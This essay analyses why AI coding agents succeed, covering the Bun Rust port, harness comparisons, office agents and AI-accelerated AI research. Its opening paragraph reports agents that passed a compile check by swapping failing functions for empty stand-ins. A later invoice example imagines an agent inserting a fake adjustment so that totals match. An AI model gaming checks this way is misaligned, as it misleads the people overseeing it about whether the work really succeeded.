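The agents also found a way around one of the checks. When told to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed long explanations, and the problem stopped within hours. But a person had to notice that the check no longer measured what he wanted.

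Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley (2026), asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why tests that missed so many bugs in the old code should be trusted with a million new lines. The port did introduce 19 known faults that the tests missed, all since fixed. In one, the agents left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests missed this because none of them exceeded the new limit, as real projects did.

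Part of the answer is that the tests needed to catch fewer bugs this time. A port succeeds if the new program is as good as the old one, so users are no worse off if the tests miss a bug that was already there. Rust's compiler also catches many memory errors that tests tend to miss, except in the roughly 4% of the code that the developers exempted from some of its rules. The new version has also been used heavily since. Willison found in July 2026 that Claude Code was already running on it, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change.

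Few projects are as well prepared as Bun was. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a port like Bun's needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. He quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who thinks the model is best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions".

### Whether checking is easier than producing

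This view assumes that checking a result is easier than producing it. It often is, as with sudoku, but Wei gives several exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

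When AI speeds up producing work but not checking it, the imbalance between the two gets worse. The software researcher Martin Monperrus points out that AI can write a scientific paper in minutes, while reviewers still need hours to judge it. He advises, "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". Software security has the same problem. An attacker needs only one good place to hide a flaw. One input is enough to show that a program has a flaw, but showing that it has none requires an argument that covers every input.

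One reply is that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so a second AI can look for flaws and a person or a test can confirm each one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) presents a similar checker, in which one part proposes errors and another votes repeatedly on whether each is real. This lets reviewers check more work in the same time. But if the search finds nothing, the person in charge can't tell whether the program is sound or the search missed something.

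Another reply is that the client can make the producer do more of the work of checking, by refusing any program that is too obscure to follow or by asking for a proof along with it. Even if nobody could read a whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a program such as Lean could check every step. But formal proof works only for claims that someone can state in a formal language, which rules out claims such as "this diet is healthy".

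Wei's own reply is that people can prepare a check in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and enough good test cases make it trivial to check a program. I think this is the most important reply for training, because developers can reuse the same check. A week spent writing tests is hard to justify for a single bug fix but worthwhile for a million training attempts. Preparation can't make every check fast, though, since measuring the effects of ten years on a diet of bison and broccoli would still take ten years.

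How easily a computer can check a task therefore depends partly on how much work people have already put into making it checkable. Programmers spent decades writing tests for their own reasons, and AI developers benefited from them.

### Where laboratories spend their effort

Karpathy later added a second factor, saying in an April 2026 talk that the pattern of strengths and weaknesses is "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care'" (Karpathy, 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, edited transcript). Labs build more training environments for economically valuable work, and code is very valuable.

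Karpathy's examples support the second factor better than the first. He attributes the improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 largely to chess games that OpenAI added to the training data, though many people took it as a sign of greater general ability. A program could score a chess game just as easily before, so the difference was the data. Models were also notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", though a one-line program can check the count. He also says that leading models may still advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, without the car. That answer is easy to mark wrong too, but presumably few developers had thought to train on the question.

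Karpathy sees the same pattern within coding. Agents' code often works but is bloated and brittle, and he suspects this is because training doesn't reward elegance, or doesn't reward it well enough.

The addition makes the view more realistic but harder to test. If an agent fails at a checkable task, a defender can say the laboratories didn't care about it. If it succeeds at a task that seemed uncheckable, the defender can say somebody found a way to check it, and Karpathy thinks almost everything can be made checkable to some extent. An AI-written summary he published with the transcript multiplies four factors: verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. Coding scores highly on all four, so its success can't show which matters most.

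Still, his advice to company founders suggests a way to test this view. He tells them to look for valuable, checkable fields that the leading laboratories have neglected, and says that a company that builds its own training environment there can get good results even if existing models do badly. If he is right, models in such a field should improve quickly once somebody builds a way to check their results, even without a huge public record of solved problems like the one for coding. If they improve only after somebody also collects millions of worked examples, the supply of data explains more of coding's success than the checks do.

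## The view that the software around the model does the work

Claude Code combines a language model on Anthropic's servers with about half a million lines of ordinary software on the user's computer. Anthropic accidentally exposed that software in March 2026 by including a debugging file in a routine update, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that this software makes Claude Code good, and that a larger model would not have done the same.

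### Marcus's argument

For 25 years Marcus has argued for neurosymbolic AI, which joins a neural network to a symbolic system. A symbolic system follows explicit rules, as a calculator or a traditional chess program does. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes hybrids in which the neural network recognises patterns and classical methods help with planning and reasoning. Its example is a robot from Tufts University that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces one at a time without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved a three-piece version 95% of the time, while the best purely neural system did so 34% of the time. With a fourth piece, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural systems failed.

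Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, also credits the software around the model, writing that "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." His main evidence is a 3,167-line "kernel" called print.ts, which he describes as largely one big IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points. He thinks Anthropic wrote it because language models are too erratic when a pattern has to be exactly right. He infers that adding some symbolic AI can achieve much more than scaling alone, and that investors should move their money accordingly.

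He doesn't conclude that success in coding will spread to every other field. In 2020 he set out a four-part programme in which joining the two kinds of system is only the "starting point". The programme also calls for stored knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. He says that Claude Code still makes plenty of mistakes and can't be trusted. In his view, a harness as good as Claude Code's would not be enough to make an agent reliable in law or science.

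### What print.ts does

Marcus's figures match those in Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, which presents them as evidence of bad engineering. It describes the 3,167 lines as a single function in print.ts. *Inside Claude Code*, an analysis of the leaked code, puts the whole file at about 4,400 lines. The file runs Claude Code's `--print` mode, which Anthropic offers for scripts and other uses without an interactive screen. It reads incoming messages, handles interruptions, switches between models and passes on permission requests. Someone who opens Claude Code and types a request uses a different interface.

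Tech Trenches also repeats a programmer's list of the function's contents, which includes "the agent run loop". That would make the function more important, but *Inside Claude Code* puts the loop that calls the model in another file, query.ts. The loop in print.ts only sorts incoming messages. A second analysis, *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*, agrees and adds that interactive and non-interactive sessions share the loop in query.ts.

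Marcus therefore picked the wrong file, but he could make the same argument about query.ts, which is also conventional code. The more serious problem is that the code makes few of the decisions. The symbolic planner in the Tufts robot works out the moves, whereas in Claude Code the model chooses which file to read, what to change and, usually, when to stop. The software carries out these choices, blocks forbidden commands and enforces limits on cost and length. Neither analysis describes any rules for finding or fixing a bug. The software even relies on the model for some of its own work, using Claude to summarise conversations that have grown too long.

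For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses, including Claude Code's. They found that most of the code in the commercial products deals with safety, the user's experience and extensions, and has little to do with completing tasks. In OpenCode, a popular open-source harness, about three-fifths of the code is for its apps and other ways of connecting to it.

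### The same model in different harnesses

If coding agents succeed because of the elaborate software around the model, a model should do much worse without it. A good test is mini-SWE-agent, whose main component has fewer than 100 lines of code, according to SWE-bench (2025). Its makers had earlier built SWE-agent, which gave models special tools for viewing and editing files. The smaller version gives models only a shell, a program that runs typed commands.

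In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the same models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, without internet access so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the models solved on most of SWE-bench Verified, in the first run of each combination of model and harness.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
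|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5 | 69.7 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 of the tasks) | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |

Changing the model shifts the score by more than 20 points, while changing the harness usually shifts it by a few. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points. Even Anthropic's own model scores only about two points higher in Claude Code. On the 45 hardest tasks, it solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

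Agents' results vary between runs, so Liu and Han also reran combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun typically switched 13% of the outcomes between pass and fail. Changing the harness also switched 13%, and changing the model switched 26%. They then ran Claude Opus 5 in a September 2025 release of Claude Code. It solved 34 of the 45 tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in the current release, so a year of work on the harness had made almost no difference to its success.

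Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, after removing or correcting the faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. They ran three models in three harnesses. The best and worst harnesses were less than two points apart for two of the models and 7.5 points apart for the third, Inkling. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in success, and the choice of harness explained 0.3%. Both shares are small because the models were all fairly good, and most of the variation came from the difficulty of the tasks and from chance.

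### When the harness matters

A bad harness can make a good model perform well below its ability. In the table, Qwen3.8-27B does eight or nine points worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode limits the length of each response and doesn't ask the model to continue when a response gets cut off. Thirty-four attempts ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han also cite a harness that scored 19% when its developers had barely connected it to a benchmark and 73% when they had connected it properly.

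The best evidence for Marcus comes from *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), in which changing only the conventional software around a model made a large difference to its results. Lewis gave the model a context window of 20,480 tokens, whereas some current models can handle a million. One version of the harness kept the whole conversation. The other shortened old tool results by fixed rules and stepped in when the model repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second, and three other models also improved with the second.

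The effect probably shrinks when the context window is large. mini-SWE-agent can't shorten a conversation, and with Qwen3.8-27B it ran out of space on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks. But both other harnesses, which do shorten conversations, failed eight of those 11.

Other comparisons report wider gaps than the table does. *Position* (2026) cites differences of 4 to 10 points for Claude Opus 4.5 between standard and custom harnesses. But many such figures come from single runs, and Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of the same setup differed by as much as six points. The harness has a larger effect on token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, while success rates differed by at most eight points.

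### Newer models in the same harness

Scores in mini-SWE-agent have risen a great deal as models have improved. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* (Lieret and Jimenez, 2026), released in May 2026, advertised a score of 74% on SWE-bench Verified with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, by 1 September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% in the same harness, and two models from other companies had passed 96%.

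These scores come from different testers, and leaked answers may explain some of the rise. But a model stores memorised answers in its weights, so any gain from leaks would come from the model rather than the harness. A few dozen extra lines of code in mini-SWE-agent couldn't plausibly account for 23 points.

The rise doesn't show that scaling alone works, because newer models differ from older ones in size, data and amount of reinforcement learning, much of which used test suites. Marcus could argue that symbolic tools improved the models during training. That is a better argument than the one about print.ts, but the credit would then belong to automatic checks rather than to the software around the finished model.

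### Whether compilers and tests count as part of the system

Marcus also defines neurosymbolic AI more broadly. He writes that anyone who calls code is relying on symbolic AI for a major part of the work. Compilers and tests follow explicit rules even when a model runs them. By this definition, mini-SWE-agent is also neurosymbolic, because the model can use its shell to run Python and the project's tests.

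Marcus is right that such a system is more than a language model. The dispute is partly about what counts as part of the system. Someone who counts only the model and the harness will find very little symbolic reasoning in mini-SWE-agent, while someone who also counts Python will find a lot. But counting Python doesn't explain why coding agents improved so much in 2026, since agents could already run Python and tests before then.

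This view does describe a useful division of labour. A language model that adds up 10,000 numbers without running code will probably make a mistake, but if it writes a line of Python, the computer will add them correctly. Marcus complains that the Tufts robot's planner was built for one purpose, and says he would prefer a general system that works out what each occasion needs. A coding agent comes close to this, because it can write and run a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of pieces. But the model has to write that program, so the success is also evidence of what the model can do.

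To test how much an agent needs these tools while it works, Liu and Han took away Claude Code's shell, so Claude Opus 5 could read and edit files but not run anything. It still solved 34 of the 45 hardest tasks, one or two fewer than usual, and wrote about twice as much reasoning. This was a single run on a public benchmark, and the model may have remembered some of the fixes. Still, the result suggests that a strong model can often work out what a program will do without running it.

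Dan and colleagues found a stronger link between testing and success. In their runs, agents that tested their work after the last edit had about twice the odds of solving the task. This may be partly because agents already close to a solution were more likely to get as far as testing it. Weaker models may also need the tests more, and all three models in the study scored below Opus 5.

### What this means for other fields

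If Marcus is right that coding agents succeed because of the harness, then progress in each field will depend on engineers who write rules for it. A law firm would need a large body of software that encodes how contracts work, and a better language model would add little. Fields whose experts can't write down what they know would progress more slowly.

If agents succeed mainly because of the model, a simple harness should be enough in other fields too, and agents should improve there whenever the models do. There is some evidence that a simple harness is enough. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved between 87% and 89% of a set of spreadsheet tasks in each of Liu and Han's three harnesses. *SciWorkBench* (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex was consistently the better harness on biology, chemistry and physics tasks, and that the difference depended on the model. But agents can run programs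 in these fields as well, so the results don't show how well a simple harness would work where running programs doesn't help.

On the broader definition, agents' success in a field depends on whether it has exact tools that they can use. Accountants have spreadsheets and engineers have simulations, but no program can calculate for a lawyer whether a court will uphold an unusual clause. The result without a shell may not carry over to such a field, because Claude Opus 5 had presumably practised on many programs that it could run before Liu and Han took the shell away, and no model could practise on unusual clauses in the same way.

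## The view that coding agents are general agents

LeCun, Newport and Karpathy treat coding as one kind of work among many, and ask what makes it easier for language models than the rest. Some programmers think this is the wrong comparison, because an agent that can write and run programs can use them to do work outside programming. An accountant's records, a recruiter's list of candidates and a biologist's measurements are all stored in files or behind web services, where a program can read and change them. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, calls Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. He says it can help with any computer task that a person could do by running code or typing commands. He thinks that includes nearly every computer task, if the user knows what they're doing.

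On this view, agents should become useful in a new field as soon as programs can access the materials people work with there. ChatGPT Agent's fourteen minutes with a drop-down menu can also be interpreted differently on this view. An agent that clicks through a website has to find the menu, open it and select the right option, but an agent that writes code can sometimes request the same listings directly from the site's server, with the menu option included in the request. Many sites don't allow this, so the agent may still have to use the menu.

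### Acting by writing code

Early agents chose from a fixed set of commands, which they wrote as text or in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, had models write Python instead, a design they called CodeAct. Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest of 30 flights. With fixed commands, it asks for the first price, waits for the result, asks for the second, and so on for 30 rounds. With Python, it can write this:

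```python
prices = {f: get_price(f) for f in flights}
print(min(prices, key=prices.get))
```

In one round, the program fetches all 30 prices, stores them and prints the cheapest flight. The model can also use the many packages that programmers have already published.

Wang and colleagues compared the three formats on 17 models. When a task needed only one command, code had no consistent advantage. The newest version of GPT-4 tested got 82.7% of these tasks right with JSON and 76.7% with code. Wang and colleagues also wrote 82 harder tasks, on subjects such as finance and travel planning, which usually required combining several tools. On these, the same model succeeded 74.4% of the time with code, 53.7% with text commands and 52.4% with JSON, and it needed about two fewer rounds with code. For this model, the benefit came from combining steps rather than from greater familiarity with Python.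 Weak models did poorly even with code, and no open model solved more than 16% of the harder tasks in any format.

The tasks came from several fields, but each had a known answer, and the model could keep trying until it got that answer or had used ten rounds. Few people who ask an agent to plan a trip have a known answer to check its attempts against.

### Skills that carry over between tasks

An agent that can act on any file still has to find the right one. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied which skills different software tasks share. They found that about 70% of the actions in successful sessions were reasoning, exploring the project or writing the solution. The agents also explored with the same few commands. For example, grep, which searches files for text, made up 35% of the exploring steps in bug fixing and 37% in writing tests, though only 5% in building a library.

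Xie and colleagues then designed four exercises to teach these shared skills:

- find a function from a description of what it does
- find the code responsible for a reported bug
- find everything that a given function calls
- rewrite a function after someone has deleted its contents

In the first three exercises, the agent only has to leave a comment in the right place. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model from 2024, was trained to imitate about 4,400 successful sessions by stronger models. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 32.4%, although none of the exercises involved fixing a bug. The model also improved at writing tests, from 9.0% to 16.9%, and at building libraries, from 8.3% to 13.5%. A smaller model improved slightly more at bug fixing after training on 500 exercises in finding functions than after training on 491 sessions of actual bug fixing.

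But small changes to the exercises could make them much less useful. When the agent wrote its plan in a message instead of in a comment, most of the benefit to bug fixing disappeared. Exercises in a single file, with nothing to search, also transferred poorly. One stronger model tended to think in one turn and use a tool in the next, and the model that imitated it learned to think but never use tools.

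Finding one contract among thousands takes much the same searching, often with the same command, so it is reasonable to expect some of this skill to carry over to office work. *Hybrid-Gym* doesn't test this, since all its tasks are in software. If moving a plan from a file to a message can undo the training, skill with source files may not extend to spreadsheets. Larger models with more varied training may be less sensitive to such changes.

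### Coding agents in the office

The podcaster swyx, in Latent Space's *AIE Europe Debrief + Agent Labs Thesis* (2026), said that 2025 was the year of coding agents and 2026 would be the year of "coding agents breaking containment to do everything else". He argues that software eats the world and coding agents eat software, so coding agents eat the world. He is involved with Cognition, which sells a coding agent, so he has an interest in this being true. His own business still pays $200,000 a year for software to manage events and sponsors, though he thinks he could build a replacement for about $2,000. He has put it off, partly because he would have to get the rest of his team to switch too.

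Companies were already selling coding agents for office work when he said this. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the company expected developers to use Claude Code for coding, but they soon used it "for almost everything else". In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which has the same foundations as Claude Code but a simpler interface. Once the user gives it access to a folder, Cowork can sort the files, turn screenshots into an expense spreadsheet or draft a report from notes. Anthropic warns that it can also delete files if it misunderstands an instruction. In July OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Work, an office agent that contains Codex technology, according to the company's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). By late September, ChatGPT Work and Codex together had over 35 million weekly users, compared with 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, according to IT之家's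 *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

One of these users is Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor at California State University. Codex helps him write scripts that update the assignments, calendars and announcements on his course website, which he estimates saves him four to five hours a week. His story comes from OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), which promotes Codex, but it is a good example of what the view claims, because a program can do some of the work of teaching even though teaching isn't software work. About 20% of Codex's five million weekly users in June were what OpenAI calls knowledge workers, as distinct from developers. In a given week, 72% of them used Codex to produce things like documents and images, and 46% used it to write code.

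Most of the office work people give these agents is peripheral to their jobs. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) classifies 1.2 million sessions from May. A third were for business operations, such as reconciling spreadsheets or combining updates into one report, and another 16% were for drafts, slides and similar writing. Software development accounted for 8.7%, and legal and compliance work for 1.3%. Anthropic calls much of this "the work around the work". A lawyer might use Cowork to format and file documents but handle the difficult cases personally, whereas developers use Claude Code for the main part of their job. This could mean that agents are worse at the main part of other jobs, or only that people don't trust them with it yet.

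*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that habit matters. It reports what share of the text people got from ChatGPT and Codex came from Codex. In companies outside OpenAI, the share was 26.8% for the average engineer and 1.9% for the average legal worker. Inside OpenAI, legal and recruiting staff barely used Codex in January 2026. By early April their share was about 20%, and within a month it was about 75%. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time and doesn't limit its staff's usage. The models alone can't explain why legal workers elsewhere used Codex so much less. But all the researchers work for OpenAI or do paid work for it, and the amount of text an agent produces doesn't show whether the text is any good.

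### Reconciling 400 invoices

Suppose a company has 400 supplier invoices in PDF files and a ledger spreadsheet where a clerk has recorded each one. An accountant asks an agent to find every discrepancy between the invoices and the ledger.

The agent writes a program that extracts the supplier, invoice number and amounts from each PDF. Some invoices are scans, which the model has to read as images. The program can check that there are 400 records and that the price plus tax equals the total on each one. If the model misreads a digit in an amount, the amounts won't add up.

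The program then looks for each invoice in the ledger. It finds that 397 have exactly one entry, with the right amount. An invoice for $2,400 appears twice, one for $5,910 appears as $5,190, and one for $1,850 is missing. If these are the only errors, the ledger's total should differ from the invoices' total by

$$2{,}400 - 720 - 1{,}850 = -170.$$

The program adds up both totals and confirms that the ledger is $170 too low.

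Checking only that the totals match would be a much weaker check. If the missing invoice had been for $1,680, the totals would have matched even though all three errors were still in the ledger. An agent told only to make the totals match could also add a $170 "adjustment", much as the agents porting Bun satisfied the compiler with functions that did nothing.

One of the 397 matching invoices is from a lift company, which charged $3,200 for an emergency repair. It matches because the clerk copied the amount from the invoice. The accountant still needs to know whether anyone repaired the lift and whether the company's maintenance contract already covered the repair, and arithmetic can't answer either question.

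| Step | What becomes code | Automatic check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices | Extracting text from the PDFs | There are 400 records, and price plus tax equals each total | What an unclear scan says |
| Match them to the ledger | Comparing suppliers and invoice numbers | Each invoice has exactly one entry | Whether two similar names are the same supplier |
| Explain the differences | Listing them and adding them up | They account for the gap between the totals | Why an invoice is missing |
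| Approve the charges | Collecting orders, contracts and past invoices | Partial, such as whether an order exists | Whether the charge is legitimate |

### Knowing whether the work is right

The main objection to the general-agent view is that turning a task into code lets an agent act without giving it a way to check whether it acted well. For example, the agent could pay the lift company with one more line of code, but the bank's system would report a successful payment whether or not anyone had repaired the lift.

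In *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, Haldar argues that most other fields lack the quick, clear results of coding, and that much of what their experts know is unwritten. An accountant may know, for instance, that a particular lift company tends to charge for repairs that the contract covers.

Haldar also thinks that most fields need a fixed sequence of steps more than they need an agent that plans its own. This is less of a problem for the general-agent view, because a coding agent can write the fixed sequence as a program. Once the invoice program works, the accountant can run it every month and needs the agent only when something changes.

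Defenders of the view can reply that programs can partly check many tasks. A program can't determine whether the repair was legitimate, but it can look for an order, search the contract for the word "emergency" and count how often the company has charged for emergencies before. Suppose 4 of the 400 invoices are improper, and these checks flag three of them along with 5% of the other 396. The accountant then has about 23 invoices to examine instead of 400.

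This saves a lot of work, but the company still pays the fourth improper invoice. It may never find out, because a padded invoice that gets past the checks doesn't cause a crash or a complaint later, as a missed bug often does. So nobody learns that the checks need improving. A dishonest supplier who knows what the program checks can also put a real order number on a false invoice.

The person using the agent can supply some of the missing judgement. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The paper counts a session as a verified success only if there is evidence such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit approval. People in software jobs reached verified success in 30% of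 sessions, and people in other jobs did so in 26%. These similar rates may not mean that the agent is almost as useful to everyone else as it is to programmers, because much office work leaves no better evidence of success than the user's approval, and a user can approve a reconciliation that is wrong.

Knowledge of the task made a larger difference than occupation. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Users didn't have to be programmers for Anthropic's classifier to count them as experts. One example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and notices the unusual case the script gets wrong at the end of the month.

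## The view that automating AI research would extend the gains to everything else

If coding agents speed up AI research, they could transform other kinds of work that they can't yet do well. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, made this argument in November 2026 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He concedes that today's AIs are "worse than humans at almost everything". He says GPT-6 can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't edit his videos. He therefore accepts that the success of coding agents is narrow, but he still expects it to have general consequences, because one of the few jobs that AI may soon do well is making better AI.

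### Patel's argument

Patel sets out his case in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI improves very quickly at well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check, as it has in mathematics.
2. AI research has many checkable measures of success, so AI will soon do it as well as the best human researchers.
3. Better ways of training AI turn out to be useful in many fields, whatever researchers first tested them on.
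4. Automated AI research will therefore produce AI that is good at everything else.

Patel thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. After that, he expects one year to bring as much progress as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-6. He thinks AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. If he is right, AI could master law even though no program can judge a legal argument, as long as programs can judge AI research.

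The philosopher Toby Ord objects that although AI has started to automate proofs, there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He also thinks the limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want proofs partly for the new ideas they contain, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work. Working through thousands of obscure conjectures would add little to mathematics, but trying thousands of small changes to a training method and keeping the ones that help could be very valuable.

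This is a good reason to expect many small improvements, but AI has also depended on a few large ones, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Patel reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since many researchers already knew about its main component. But it is much easier to see which ideas to combine after someone has combined them.

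### Whether a program can judge AI research

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that someone has to define a measure before it can be improved. Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game, and that Patel skips this work.

Patel answers that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, already has such a measure in the model's prediction error on text it hasn't seen. He suggests several others, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or how fast one trained only on text written by 1700 could work out general relativity. These test how well a system learns or reasons, so nobody has to define good nursing or good legal advice, which makes them a strong answer to part of Wu's objection.

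However, models with similar prediction error can differ considerably in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same error but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which needs tasks and some way to score them. Wu's problem applies here too, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good attempt.

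A recent improvement in models' prediction error may also be limited to code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Since February 2026 the error has been falling about seven times faster than before. But OpenAI measured it on data from its own codebase, so the figures don't show whether models have improved as quickly at predicting other kinds of text.

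### How much AI is speeding up AI research

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up research there. Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

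The main public evidence is Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities. Since October 2025 the models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that without the unreleased models, one could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

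METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was confident, though, that faster growth in computing for training didn't explain the change, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

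The assessment supports Patel's claim that AI can speed up AI research. It is much less informative about whether the gains will extend to everything else, since most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

Doubling the overall pace probably requires a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.) Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, better methods must then arrive three times as fast to double the total:

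$$0.5 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2.$$

Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows only with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes each researcher about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. If these figures are right, they show how much the shortage of computing power holds research back, since a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace.

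Anthropic also reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

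A company that uses its own model as the judge may get an inflated result, though a rise from 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be only a grading error. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't show how much faster research goes. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

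### Choosing which experiments to run

Agents can already write and run experiments, since that is coding. To replace researchers, they would also have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill that researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill on eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and adapting an existing model. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip.

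Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, to work under the same conditions. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts cost about $282, while an expert's cost $9,123. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results has improved at a steady rate since 2023, doubling every 14.6 months. The recent acceleration is therefore mostly in how quickly models reach a good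 result, rather than in how good the result is.

The tasks were also unusually easy to check. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and researchers could see how well each attempt had done. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. The lower figure understates the model's ability because the experts could see their scores, and four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. Still, the drop is consistent with AI doing best when it can check its work.

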